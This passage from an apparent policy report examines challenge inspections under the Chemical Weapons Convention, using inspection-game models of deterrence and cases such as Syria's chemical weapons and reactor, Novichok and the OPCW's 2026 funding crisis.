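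Yet the ministry also says that managed access can protect most classified items from chemical inspectors. Its job is to guard these secrets, so it has little reason to play down the danger. Hosts also have their own people accompany the inspectors. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority (UKNA) usually sends two officials and a technical adviser to routine chemical inspections to help companies protect confidential information and manage access.

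Managed access still leaves some secrets at risk, and the risk depends partly on what inspectors are looking for. The conventional-forces treaty excluded rooms with entrances less than two metres wide unless they contained treaty-limited weapons. A tank cannot pass through a narrow door, so the rule protected many offices and laboratories without hindering inspectors much. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exclusion, since a person can carry a chemical shell through an ordinary doorway.

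Inspectors can sometimes use instruments to check what they need to know without seeing the secret. Cooper notes that X-rays, ultrasound or neutrons can help establish what is inside a munition without opening it. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to develop a stricter version for nuclear warheads, described in their paper for the NPT Review Conference (2010). Their "information barrier" compares a radiation measurement with criteria set in advance and displays only a pass or a fail. In December 2008 the two countries tested managed access at mock facilities in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the state without nuclear weapons.

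A pass-or-fail device has the same drawback as blinding software. Inspectors see only the answer, so they cannot easily tell whether the device is faulty or somebody has tampered with it. Both sides must trust the device before they use it and agree in advance on what counts as a pass. Inspectors checking an AI model without seeing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, would face the same difficulty.

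Managed access is hardest when legitimate secrets look like evidence of a violation. A site can cover a radar with a cloth and still let inspectors see chemical pipework, but a vaccine maker cannot hide its methods without also hiding what inspectors would need to see to detect a weapons programme. This is why the United States could object both that the biological weapons protocol would put confidential information at risk and that it would do little to verify compliance.

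## How the right to inspect could deter cheating

Managed access can leave inspectors with doubts, but an inspection does not have to settle every question to be useful. A government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat at all. Tucker describes challenge inspections as a "safety net" meant to detect hidden weapons programmes and so deter them. The argument that they deter has four premises:

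- The government would rather comply than be caught cheating.
- It believes that other states have a real chance of exposing it.
- It expects a penalty if they do.
- It compares this risk with what it would gain from cheating, and complies if the risk is too high.

The first premise does not hold for some governments. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) works out the conditions for deterrence in a model of a nuclear testing treaty. Even certain detection would not deter a government that would rather be caught violating the treaty than comply with it. A government may have this preference if it thinks only a nuclear weapon can save it from invasion.

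### Four steps to exposure

The chance that other states expose a cheat is the product of four chances. Each one assumes that the steps before it have already happened. With invented figures, they might be:

- Somebody becomes suspicious of the site: 0.5.
- A state then requests an inspection: 0.1.
- The inspected state gives access: 0.9.
- The inspectors find evidence: 0.5.

The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0225, or about 2%. If the chance of a request rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the product rises to 0.18, or 18%. Perfect intelligence alone would raise the original 2% to only 4.5%, as would inspectors who never missed a violation. Guaranteed access alone would raise it to 2.5%. Better instruments and stronger access rights therefore add little if governments rarely request inspections.

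The 18% is probably too high, because governments that request inspections more readily will act on weaker tips, which give inspectors less help in deciding where to look. If this lowered the chance of finding evidence from 0.5 to 0.3, the product would be about 11%, still nearly five times the original figure.

Deterrence depends on the cheat's own estimate of these chances. A government that has never seen anyone use the right may put the chance of a request close to zero, even if its rivals would make one. Tucker reports that in 2002 some officials and analysts feared that challenge inspections would lose their power to deter if no state requested one soon.

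### Penalties and refusals

Exposure deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Let *b* be what a government gains from cheating if it isn't caught, and *c* what it loses if it is. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of being caught and punished exceeds *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*). If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, the threshold is 20%, and the improved chain falls just short at 18%. At the original 2%, the loss would have to be more than 43 times the gain to deter cheating.

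If only half of exposed cheats suffer a penalty and the rest keep what they gained, the 18% falls to 9%. This could easily happen under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a suspect's allies on the council can block a finding against it.

A guilty government can also avoid exposure by turning the inspectors away. If refusing had no consequences, every cheat would refuse, and the chance of exposure would be zero however good the inspectors were. If other governments instead treat a refusal as they would a proven violation, refusals count as exposures too. The chance of exposure then becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.22, which is above the 20% threshold, so cheating is no longer worthwhile.

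The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be likely enough to deter refusal, but it does not have to be certain. In this example, a cheat that admits inspectors has a 50% chance of being caught, so it does better to refuse if it expects refusals to bring the same penalty less than half the time. If inspectors became good enough to find 90% of violations, other governments would have to punish at least 90% of refusals to deter cheats from refusing. Better inspectors are therefore worth less than they seem if other governments respond weakly to refusals.

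### A simple inspection game

The chance of a request is a fixed input to the chain. In practice, a government decides whether to request an inspection partly by guessing whether the suspect is cheating, and the suspect decides whether to cheat partly by guessing whether a request will come. Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game.

In the simplest version, one state (the suspect) chooses whether to cheat and another chooses whether to request an inspection, each without knowing the other's choice. The suspect gets *b* for cheating successfully, loses *c* if caught and gets nothing for complying. The other state loses *k* by requesting an inspection, whatever the inspectors find. That loss could include money, a diplomatic quarrel, the exposure of an intelligence source or a retaliatory inspection. Catching a cheat is worth *g* to the other state. If the suspect is cheating,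 an inspection finds the violation with probability *f*, which combines the last two steps of the chain (access and evidence).

Neither state can settle on a fixed choice. If one state always requests inspections, the suspect will comply. If the suspect always complies, requests waste money, so the other state stops making them. The suspect will then cheat, which makes requests worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both states act unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other no reason to change.

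Let *q* be the chance of a request. A cheat is caught with chance *q* × *f*, so cheating and complying are equally attractive when:

*b* × (1 − *qf*) = *c* × *qf*, which gives *q* = *b* ÷ [*f*(*b* + *c*)]

Let *p* be the chance that the suspect is cheating. A request brings an expected gain of *p* × *f* × *g* and costs *k*, so the other state is indifferent when:

*pfg* = *k*, which gives *p* = *k* ÷ (*fg*)

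Suppose that *b* = 1, *c* = 4, *f* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and *g* = 10. The probability of a request is then 1 ÷ (0.5 × 5) = 40%, and the probability that the suspect cheats is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 20%. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Chance of a request | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Being caught costs 9 instead of 4 | 20% | 20% |
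| Successful cheating gains 0.5 instead of 1 | 22% | 20% |
| Inspections find 80% of violations instead of 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| A request costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 40% | 10% |
| A catch is worth 20 instead of 10 | 40% | 10% |

A harsher penalty halves the number of requests but does not change the rate of cheating. It deters cheating at first. But if cheating falls to 10%, a request brings an expected gain of only 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than its cost. The other state then stops making requests, so cheating becomes attractive again and returns to 20%. Because there are fewer requests, slightly more cheating goes undetected. Under the harsher penalty, 18% of suspects cheat and escape (20% × 0.9), compared with 16% under the milder one (20% × 0.8).

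Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for a game between the police and drivers who might speed. He calls the usual view of penalties the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because it treats the behaviour of the police as if it did not depend on what drivers do. He found that rewards for obeying the law, like penalties for breaking it, reduce enforcement and leave the amount of crime unchanged. The argument extends to sanctions between states. By the same logic, offering trade or technology to states that comply with a treaty would reduce inspections but not cheating.

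Better inspections reduce cheating in this game, though the other state also requests fewer of them. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found the same paradox in a model of arms control, in which states use verification technology less often as it improves.

The result about penalties holds only if requests can deter cheating and are worth making. With *b* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, a suspect facing a penalty below 1 will always cheat, even if it is certain to be inspected. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 4 would therefore cut cheating from 100% to 20%, while raising it further to 9 would leave it at 20%. And if a request would harm the state making it by more than *f* × *g*, which is 5 here, no state will ever make one, and the suspect can cheat freely whatever the penalty. A state that fears losing a valuable informant or an important trade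 deal could easily be in that position.

Researchers also disagree about whether the result holds in more realistic models. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis reached the same conclusion with two more complicated games, one where players lack information about each other and one where they have more strategies. He acknowledged, however, that other models lead to different conclusions. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading, partly because the players' payoffs are not independent of each other.

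This criticism matters for treaties. If the requesting state gains more from catching a cheater when tough sanctions follow, harsher penalties raise both *g* and *c*, which reduces cheating. But harsher penalties could also raise *k*, because a suspect facing severe sanctions will fight harder against a request, and a higher *k* increases cheating.

Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that studies had not rigorously confirmed that penalties deter crime. He takes this as indirect support for his model, but the studies could also have been inconclusive because penalties had a modest effect that was hard to measure.

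### Committing to a rule in advance

Harsher penalties fail in the simple game because the requesting state asks for fewer inspections when cheating becomes rarer. If it could commit to not cutting back, the result would be very different.

Suppose the requesting state announces that it will request an inspection with a probability of 41%, just above the 40% at which the suspect is indifferent, and the suspect believes it. Cheating now has a negative expected value, so the suspect complies. The requesting state loses an average of 0.41 units per round on requests that find nothing. Without the commitment, the suspect cheats 20% of the time. If a violation does 10 units of harm and catching it undoes all of that harm, the requesting state loses an average of 2 units per round. The commitment therefore makes the requesting state much better off, even though it makes only slightly more requests.

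Penalties also deter cheating again when a fixed rule sets the chance of a request. If a treaty set that chance at 30%, a penalty of 4 would be too small to deter the suspect, but a penalty of 9 would be more than enough, since it would deter cheating even if requests were made only 20% of the time.

Game theorists use the term inspector leadership when an inspector announces a random inspection schedule and sticks to it. Michael Maschler introduced the idea in 1966, building on Dresher (1962). That study, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, was written for the RAND Corporation and examined how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic signals under a test ban. In *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider leadership a natural fit for inspections. One reason is that only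 the inspector can announce its plan openly, since a state that has promised to obey a treaty can hardly announce how often it will cheat.

Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives formulas for the best inspection schedule, and these formulas also show a weakness of quotas. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use in three years, the inspection always catches a violation that is under way, and the suspect gains 1 or loses 4 as before. The inspector should use the inspection in the first year with probability 1/7. If it is still unused, the inspector should use it in the second year with probability 1/6, and if it remains unused after that, in the third year for certain.

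A suspect that knows this schedule complies while the inspection might still come, then cheats once it has happened. The chance that the inspection has been used before the third year is 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/6) = 2/7, or 29%. Commitment therefore deters cheating only while some inspections remain. The Chemical Weapons Convention formally avoids this problem because it sets no quota on challenge inspections, but the inspectorate's budget limits how many can be carried out in practice.

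The announcement is hard to make credible. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, assumes in its games that the inspector announces the strategy "in a credible way". Weissenberger points out that an inspector whose plan has worked will be tempted to abandon it. If the suspect is complying, every further request uses resources and catches nobody. Tsebelis claims that his result holds even when the police choose their level of enforcement first, because they would cut it once drivers obeyed. That is true only if the police can cut enforcement, which commitment is meant to prevent.

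Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel" or similar device to choose when to inspect, with odds the suspect can verify. This would suit routine inspections of declared sites better than challenge inspections, because a government that accused others at random would be abusing its right to inspect.

A government could promise to request an inspection whenever the evidence against a site reaches a certain level. A treaty, including one on AI training, could also make these requests automatic. If the level is published, a cheat can try to stay just below it. The treaty could reduce this problem by adding some chance of an inspection when the evidence is a little weaker.

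An inspectorate can probably keep a promise to request inspections more easily than a government can. Its staff do not have to give up a trade deal or an alliance to request one, and they handle many cases, so they have a reputation to protect. The IAEA could make such a promise about special inspections, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention only a state could.

### What a clean inspection or a refusal proves

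Inspections also change what other governments believe about a suspect. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) explains how to calculate that change with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The result depends on how suspicious a government was beforehand, how often inspections catch violators, and how often they produce false alarms about honest states.

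Suppose the suspicion is 30%, inspections catch half of all violations, and they wrongly accuse 2% of honest states. Out of 1,000 suspects like this, 300 are guilty and 700 are honest. Inspectors find nothing at 150 of the guilty ones and at 686 of the honest ones. After a clean inspection, the chance that the suspect is guilty is therefore:

150 ÷ (150 + 686) = 0.179, or about 18%

An inspection that finds no violation lowers the suspicion from 30% to 18%, which helps an honest state but does not clear it. Other governments would have roughly this much suspicion left after the inspection at Chamberlain. An adverse finding is much more informative. Inspectors would accuse 150 of the guilty suspects and only 14 of the honest ones, so an accused state would have a 91% chance of being guilty.

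How much a clean result proves depends mainly on what share of violations the inspectors miss. If they caught 90% of violations, a clean result would reduce the suspicion to about 4%. If they caught 10%, it would still be 28%, and the inspection would have been almost pointless. A second clean inspection would bring the 18% down to 10%, but only if its chance of finding a violation did not depend on the first result, and a violator that hid something well the first time will probably do so again.

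Refusing to let inspectors in, like keeping a building closed under managed access, is strong evidence of guilt only if honest states rarely do it. Starting from the same 30% probability of guilt, if 10% of guilty states and 1% of honest ones refused entry, a state that refused would have an 81% chance of being guilty.

These calculations take the initial suspicion as given, but O'Neill warns that it should depend on the quality of the inspections. He compares two tests. The weaker one signals guilt for 30% of violators and 20% of honest states, and the better one for 76% and 10%. In his model, the better test reduces cheating from 53% to 12%. But when the better test signals guilt, the observer should be less sure of a violation (50% instead of 63%), because fewer states would dare to cheat and a larger share of the signals would be false alarms.

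O'Neill rejects the view, common among American officials in the 1980s, that a verification system is good only if its evidence is clear. A system that deters most cheating will produce some doubtful cases because it deters so well. He also constructs an example in which a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%, because it makes the observer more careful about accusing. The observer still prefers the better test because it leads to fewer false accusations.

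### Objections to the models

The right to inspect may move a violation instead of preventing it, because a cheat that fears inspection at one site can move to another where it is harder to find. If moving underground reduced the chance of suspicion from 50% to 10%, the chance of exposure in the improved chain would fall from 18% to 3.6%.

Moving has drawbacks, however, because a programme that has to stay small, use fewer people and avoid ordinary suppliers will take longer and may fail. O'Neill finds that making cheating more difficult reduces it. In the simple game, a smaller gain from cheating left its frequency at 20%. His result differs because the observer in his model doesn't know how strongly the other side wants to cheat, and the least determined cheats give up when cheating becomes harder.

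Inspectors can also change where they look. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study of how to deter two suspects with limited resources, finds that the best plan depends on how detection improves with effort. Suppose full effort at one suspect finds 60% of violations. If half the effort finds only 20%, inspectors should pick one suspect at random and spend all their effort there, which gives each suspect an average 30% risk of detection. If half the effort finds 40%, they should divide their effort equally, which gives each suspect a 40% risk.

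A more basic objection is that states do not calculate like single people. The scientists and officers who run a secret programme may keep their jobs if it continues, while the whole country suffers from sanctions if it is exposed. They may also give their leaders optimistic estimates of the risk. In the requesting state, the intelligence service may want to protect a source and the foreign ministry may be negotiating with the suspect, so the drawbacks of a request depend on who makes the decision.

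Tsebelis replies that his result also holds if players are not perfectly rational and simply repeat whatever has worked best for them. That is a reasonable defence for speeding, because drivers and the police meet thousands of times and can learn from experience. Governments have had almost no challenge inspections to learn from, so there is little reason to expect them to reach the equilibrium, and the percentages in the game are not forecasts. The four-step chain depends less on governments reaching an equilibrium, since a government only has to notice whether exposure is likely.

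Nobody knows the payoffs either. A requesting state that believes the suspect would lose 4 from the penalty may commit to requesting an inspection with 41% probability. If the suspect would lose only 2, deterrence requires a 67% probability, so cheating remains profitable under the 41% plan. Weissenberger notes that a small error can make a plan at the edge of deterrence fail badly, and suggests leaving a margin. A margin requires more requests, which means more burdens on honest states and more false accusations.

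Weissenberger also divides possible treaty partners into those that will always violate, those that will always comply and those that inspections can deter. If these groups make up 10%, 60% and 30% of states, a good inspection rule would reduce cheating from 40% of states to 10%. No rule could reduce it further, because the remaining 10% would violate regardless. If nearly all states would comply anyway, most inspections would be of honest states, and in some cases he finds it best not to verify at all.

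A government cannot easily tell whether a state it suspects is complying because it fears inspectors or because it never wanted weapons. Even decades without a violation would therefore not show that the right to inspect had deterred anyone.

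## Why the strongest right has not been used

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have often accused one another of breaking it, but as of July 2025 none had requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Director-General confirmed this to the Executive Council in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No party had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which the convention provides for reported chemical attacks.

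Greengarden, an American law student, reports in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that OPCW inspectors had made about 6,600 routine visits by October 2017. European governments have used their quota inspections thousands of times. States therefore accept visits by foreign inspectors, even at short notice, but avoid inspections that begin with an accusation.

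### The United States and Iran

In 2002, American officials spoke openly about requesting a challenge inspection. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said in an interview on 11 February that Washington was "thinking about the possibility of asking for challenge inspections". Another official said the government had identified "some candidates". Brugger's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* quotes both officials and describes American worries about how the OPCW was managed. That April the treaty parties voted, at American urging, to dismiss the Director-General, José Bustani.

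Two weeks later Bolton gave a speech, *Beyond the Axis of Evil* (Bolton, 2002), at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He argued that states must answer for breaking treaties on weapons of mass destruction, and he named Libya, Syria and Cuba as threats. These charges could not have led to a challenge inspection, because Libya and Syria had not yet joined the convention and the accusation against Cuba concerned biological weapons.

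Iran had joined in 1997. In April 2003 American delegates told an OPCW conference that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents. In November 2018 the United States accused Iran of failing to declare chemical munitions that it had sent to Libya in the 1980s. Iran denied the charges, and the United States did not request an inspection on either occasion. The invasion of Iraq may have discouraged a request in 2003. American forces had invaded the month before, and their failure to find chemical stocks there made it harder to ask other governments to trust American intelligence about neighbouring Iran.

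### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, under an agreement between the United States and Russia. The Executive Council then gave inspectors unusual powers in Syria. Any treaty party could name an undeclared Syrian site, and inspectors would visit it unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. A government with a tip about Syria could therefore use this quieter option instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

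These powers did not stop the attacks. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine onto a residential building in Douma, and the gas killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including 76 at the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

OPCW inspectors had been to Barzah twice in the previous 14 months under a separate council decision. On the second visit, in November 2017, they saw nothing that broke the convention, and their samples contained none of the chemicals it lists. Paul Walker, a disarmament expert at Green Cross International, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew so much about the sites. Greengarden argues that it should have requested one, because intelligence good enough to aim missiles would easily have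 met the convention's requirements for a request.

Greengarden also gives reasons to doubt the clean results at Barzah. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come ten days later. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and let them in on 25 February. Syria therefore had five weeks to move anything incriminating, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have allowed much less time, but it might not have settled much, because chlorine has many legal uses. Inspectors who found cylinders of it at a research centre would still have had to connect them to the attacks.

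The three governments also wanted to punish Syria and deter further attacks, which an inspection could not do by itself. But the missiles damaged the place where inspectors would have looked for evidence.

In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and ordered inspections at two sites linked to earlier attacks. Masterson reports in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (February 2021) that Syria missed the deadline and had not let the inspectors in. In April 2021 the treaty parties suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

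The extent of the cheating became clearer only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. In March 2026, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 further sites may have belonged to the old programme (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Syria amended its declaration in June, and the OPCW restored its voting rights on 9 July (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Ten days earlier, 19 of the inspectorate's 26 questions were still open, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

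### Russia, Ukraine and Sudan

Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. The attack led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a local woman. Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples, and within six weeks they had confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Germany asked for similar help in 2020 after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill. In October 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about Navalny under the convention's clarification procedure. Russia, which denies responsibility for both poisonings, replied with questions of its own.

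A challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory would have risked finding nothing. A poisoner needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which is easy to move or destroy within five days. Novichok agents were also not on the convention's lists until June 2020, so before then a laboratory that had made them could have passed an analysis limited to listed chemicals.

The main accusation in Ukraine is that Russian forces use riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. The United States made a public accusation in May 2024 and sanctioned 12 Russian entities and individuals, according to FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report that reached the same conclusion about riot control agents. The British delegate told the OPCW's annual conference that the inspectorate had confirmed the report's methods met its standards,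 and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

A challenge inspection would add little to this case. The convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare but lets police use them, so a Russian depot full of tear gas would not prove a violation. The better evidence is in the trenches in Ukraine and the bodies of casualties.

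In May 2025 the United States announced its finding that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. Sudan opened its own inquiry. British diplomats were still urging it to finish in October 2026, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, and they repeated the call in November. Britain did not propose a challenge inspection against anyone in either speech, though the two speeches also covered Russia and Ukraine. The OPCW's head told the council in October 2025 that the inspectorate has no power to begin an investigation itself, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

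### What states used instead

Since 1997 governments have built up a set of milder or more specialised procedures.

| Procedure | How it starts | Where the evidence comes from | Does it name a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A state asks another for an explanation | The suspected government's answer | No |
| Technical assistance visit | A state asks the OPCW for help on its own territory | Samples and records there | No |
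| Fact-Finding Mission (Syria, from 2014) | The Director-General set it up | Attack sites, witnesses and samples | No |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (Syria, 2015–17) | The UN Security Council set it up | Same kinds of evidence, plus attribution work | Yes |
| Investigation and Identification Team (Syria, from 2018) | A vote of the treaty parties | Same kinds of evidence, plus attribution work | Yes |
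| Challenge inspection | A state accuses another | The suspect site | The council judges from the inspectors' facts |

A technical assistance visit is attractive because the state that asks for it controls the territory. That state does not have to accuse anyone, win a vote or negotiate a perimeter with a hostile government. Britain could let the OPCW identify the poison and then accuse Russia in its own name.

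A government under chemical attack can ask for an investigation, but Syria's government was itself the main suspect. Another state could have requested one under Article IX, which would have meant a formal accusation and a dispute about access in the middle of a war. The Fact-Finding Mission instead worked with Syria's agreement and did not assign blame. By 2018 it had looked into more than 100 reported incidents, according to Masterson. But it depended on local conditions. After the Douma attack, the team waited almost a week to enter the town, which was a problem because chlorine disperses quickly.

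States then added bodies that could assign blame. The Joint Investigative Mechanism examined ten incidents and attributed four to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group. Russia ended it in 2017 by vetoing its renewal. The following year the treaty parties gave a similar job to a team inside the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

These arrangements suited the accusations better than a challenge inspection would have, because most of the accusations concerned attacks rather than hidden factories. But that cannot fully explain why states chose them, because nobody has requested the convention's own procedure for investigating attacks either. The OPCW note describes both that procedure and challenge inspection as products of "a different security and political environment". States seem to have preferred arrangements they could tailor to a single case over fixed procedures with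 deadlines, a formal accuser and a duty on the council to reach a judgement.

### The Syrian reactor

Syria also had a secret nuclear programme, where the decision to request an inspection lay with the IAEA instead of a rival state.

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. In April 2008 American officials said publicly that the original had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it had been an ordinary military building.

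Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. The agency asked to return and to see three other places that might be connected to the building, but Syria refused.

The legal conditions for a special inspection were probably met by then, since the agency had found uranium it could not explain and Syria would not help explain it. Acton and colleagues called for an inspection in 2009, and Heinonen did so in 2010, but the Director General never requested one. He may have expected Syria to refuse, as North Korea had in 1993, and he could not be sure the Board would support him.

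In May 2011 the agency concluded, without a special inspection, that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. In June its Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed action. The site stayed closed to inspectors for 18 years.

The inspectors returned in August 2026 at the new government's invitation. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that Syrian officials also led them to a second site unknown to the agency. The inspectors found a plant that had made fuel for the reactor, and a store of fuel, uranium scrap and waste. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) gives the total as about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods. The written report kept the words "very likely", but Rafael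 Grossi, the agency's head, now described a near-complete reactor without qualification. On 9 September the Board closed the case by consensus, although excavation at Deir ez-Zor was continuing.

The reactor has been found, but its purpose is still disputed. Grossi said it could have produced material for nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and thinks the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea.

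A special inspection in 2009 would probably not have uncovered the fuel. Syria had already cleared the bombed site, and the agency did not know about the second site until Syrian officials reported it. But if Syria had formally refused an inspection, the finding of non-compliance could have come up to two years earlier. The request would also have given the agency a recent precedent for using its strongest power.

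### Reasons for not asking

Diplomats and analysts usually give several reasons why nobody has requested a challenge inspection. The cases do not support all of them equally.

Governments do fear exposing intelligence sources, but this does not explain well why none requested a challenge inspection in Syria in 2018. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already revealed which buildings they suspected when they bombed Barzah, although a request would also have revealed some of their reasons. The fear is a better explanation in Russia's case, because few people can have known about the Novichok programme and a detailed request might have helped Russian officials find an informant.

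Fear of retaliation also matters most with Russia. Russia could have answered a British request by demanding an inspection of Porton Down, the British defence laboratory near Salisbury. Russian officials had already suggested the laboratory as a possible source of the poison. Britain has practised managed access more than most countries and could probably have handled the visit, but some other governments would find one harder. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why no country has requested an inspection in Sudan, which has little intelligence on American or European laboratories.

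Syria's powerful allies could not easily have stopped a request for an inspection, because blocking one takes 31 votes on the council and they never came near that number. Treaty parties outvoted Russia and Iran when they created the attribution team and again when they suspended Syria's voting rights. Allies are more useful to a violator after an inspection. Russia's veto in the Security Council protected Syria from UN sanctions however good the evidence was, so an American official might reasonably have wondered what a successful inspection would achieve.

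Some governments would also dispute the procedure. According to Greengarden, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before requesting a challenge inspection. The treaty's text does not support them, but the first state to request an inspection would have to win this argument as well as its dispute with the suspect. Later requesting states could cite the precedent, so each government has a reason to let another go first.

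The explanation that best fits the cases is that governments fear an inspection will find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, said that if inspectors found nothing in Syria, "that just gives Assad-allied Russia ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts." She was talking about missions to places where attacks had been reported, but the worry applies even more strongly to a challenge inspection, because the government requesting it risks its reputation on a claim about a particular building.

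Recent visits in Syria show how large this risk is. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that by March 2026 inspectors had visited about 20 suspected locations and found at least two that Syria might have had to declare. They found so few even though Syria had certainly cheated and its new government was helping them. War and looting had probably emptied some of the sites, and a state requesting an inspection would choose its best lead rather than a typical one. Even so, a government with good evidence about a guilty country could easily have named a site where inspectors would find nothing.

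The reactor case helps to separate these explanations. The IAEA had its own samples, did not need a state to make the accusation and had no laboratories of its own to protect from retaliation, yet it still did not use its strongest power. Like governments under the chemical treaty, it could not be sure of the result. Syria might refuse, the Board might not support the agency, and the visit might find only cleared ground. Giving the right to an inspectorate removes some obstacles to using it, but this uncertainty remains.

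### Readiness and the funding crisis of 2026

Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of requests, because the OPCW pays for the inspection and the requesting state pays little unless the council finds that it abused its right to request one. But a shortage of money could delay or weaken an inspection if a state requested one.

On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told treaty parties that the OPCW was in a "precarious situation". A quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because of US arrears, according to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The organisation had used up its €8 million reserve and would pause operational activities in December to revise its plans for 2027. Deployments to Syria might stop.

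The Times of Israel's reprint of the Reuters story, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), includes an estimate by the weapons expert Gregory Koblentz that the United States had paid 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. If so, the United States, which first proposed inspections without a right of refusal, was the largest debtor, owing €13.6 million, or about two-thirds of the missing money. The State Department declined to comment on specific payments but said it valued the OPCW's mission and efficient spending.

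Other governments have given extra money, mostly for particular purposes. Britain announced another £350,000 for the Syrian missions, but such gifts do not cover the inspectorate's general expenses. The council has approved a revised budget for 2027 that would restore routine industry inspections to 241 a year, but the members still have to pay their shares to fund it.

The Director-General would still have a legal duty to send a team if a request arrived during the pause. The OPCW has never tested what would happen then. Because the reserve would be gone and operations already on hold, it could not easily pay for the mission by cutting later routine inspections, as it would in the Chamberlain scenario.

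Some of the gaps in readiness are older and have little to do with money. The OPCW note lists what the 193 treaty parties had failed to provide by 31 May 2025:

- 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors.
- 20 had given no usable information about visas, and another 29 issued visas valid for a year or less instead of the required two.
- 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.
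- Only 94 had supplied a clearance number for unscheduled aircraft or explained how to get one quickly.

A suspected state could use any of these gaps to delay a team without openly refusing it. Staffing is also difficult because inspectors normally leave after seven years, so few stay long enough to build up experience. In November 2024, the treaty parties agreed to let the OPCW rehire former inspectors. The OPCW also continues to train its inspectors. In May 2025, 13 of them trained with live chemical agents in Slovakia, practising challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use.

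### Disuse or deterrence

The right to request a challenge inspection may have gone unused because it deters governments from keeping hidden weapons, which leaves nobody with a reason to request one. Some of the early record fits this explanation. India and South Korea both declared chemical stockpiles when they joined the convention, although neither had admitted to having them before. A government that stayed silent would have risked a challenge inspection for as long as it kept the weapons.

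Governments may have declared their weapons for other reasons, such as wanting to get rid of old and dangerous munitions. There would also be no requests if the right deterred nobody and everyone was afraid to use it. If the right deters cheating, serious accusations should be rare. Instead, they have accumulated without leading to requests, as one would expect if governments are reluctant to use the right.

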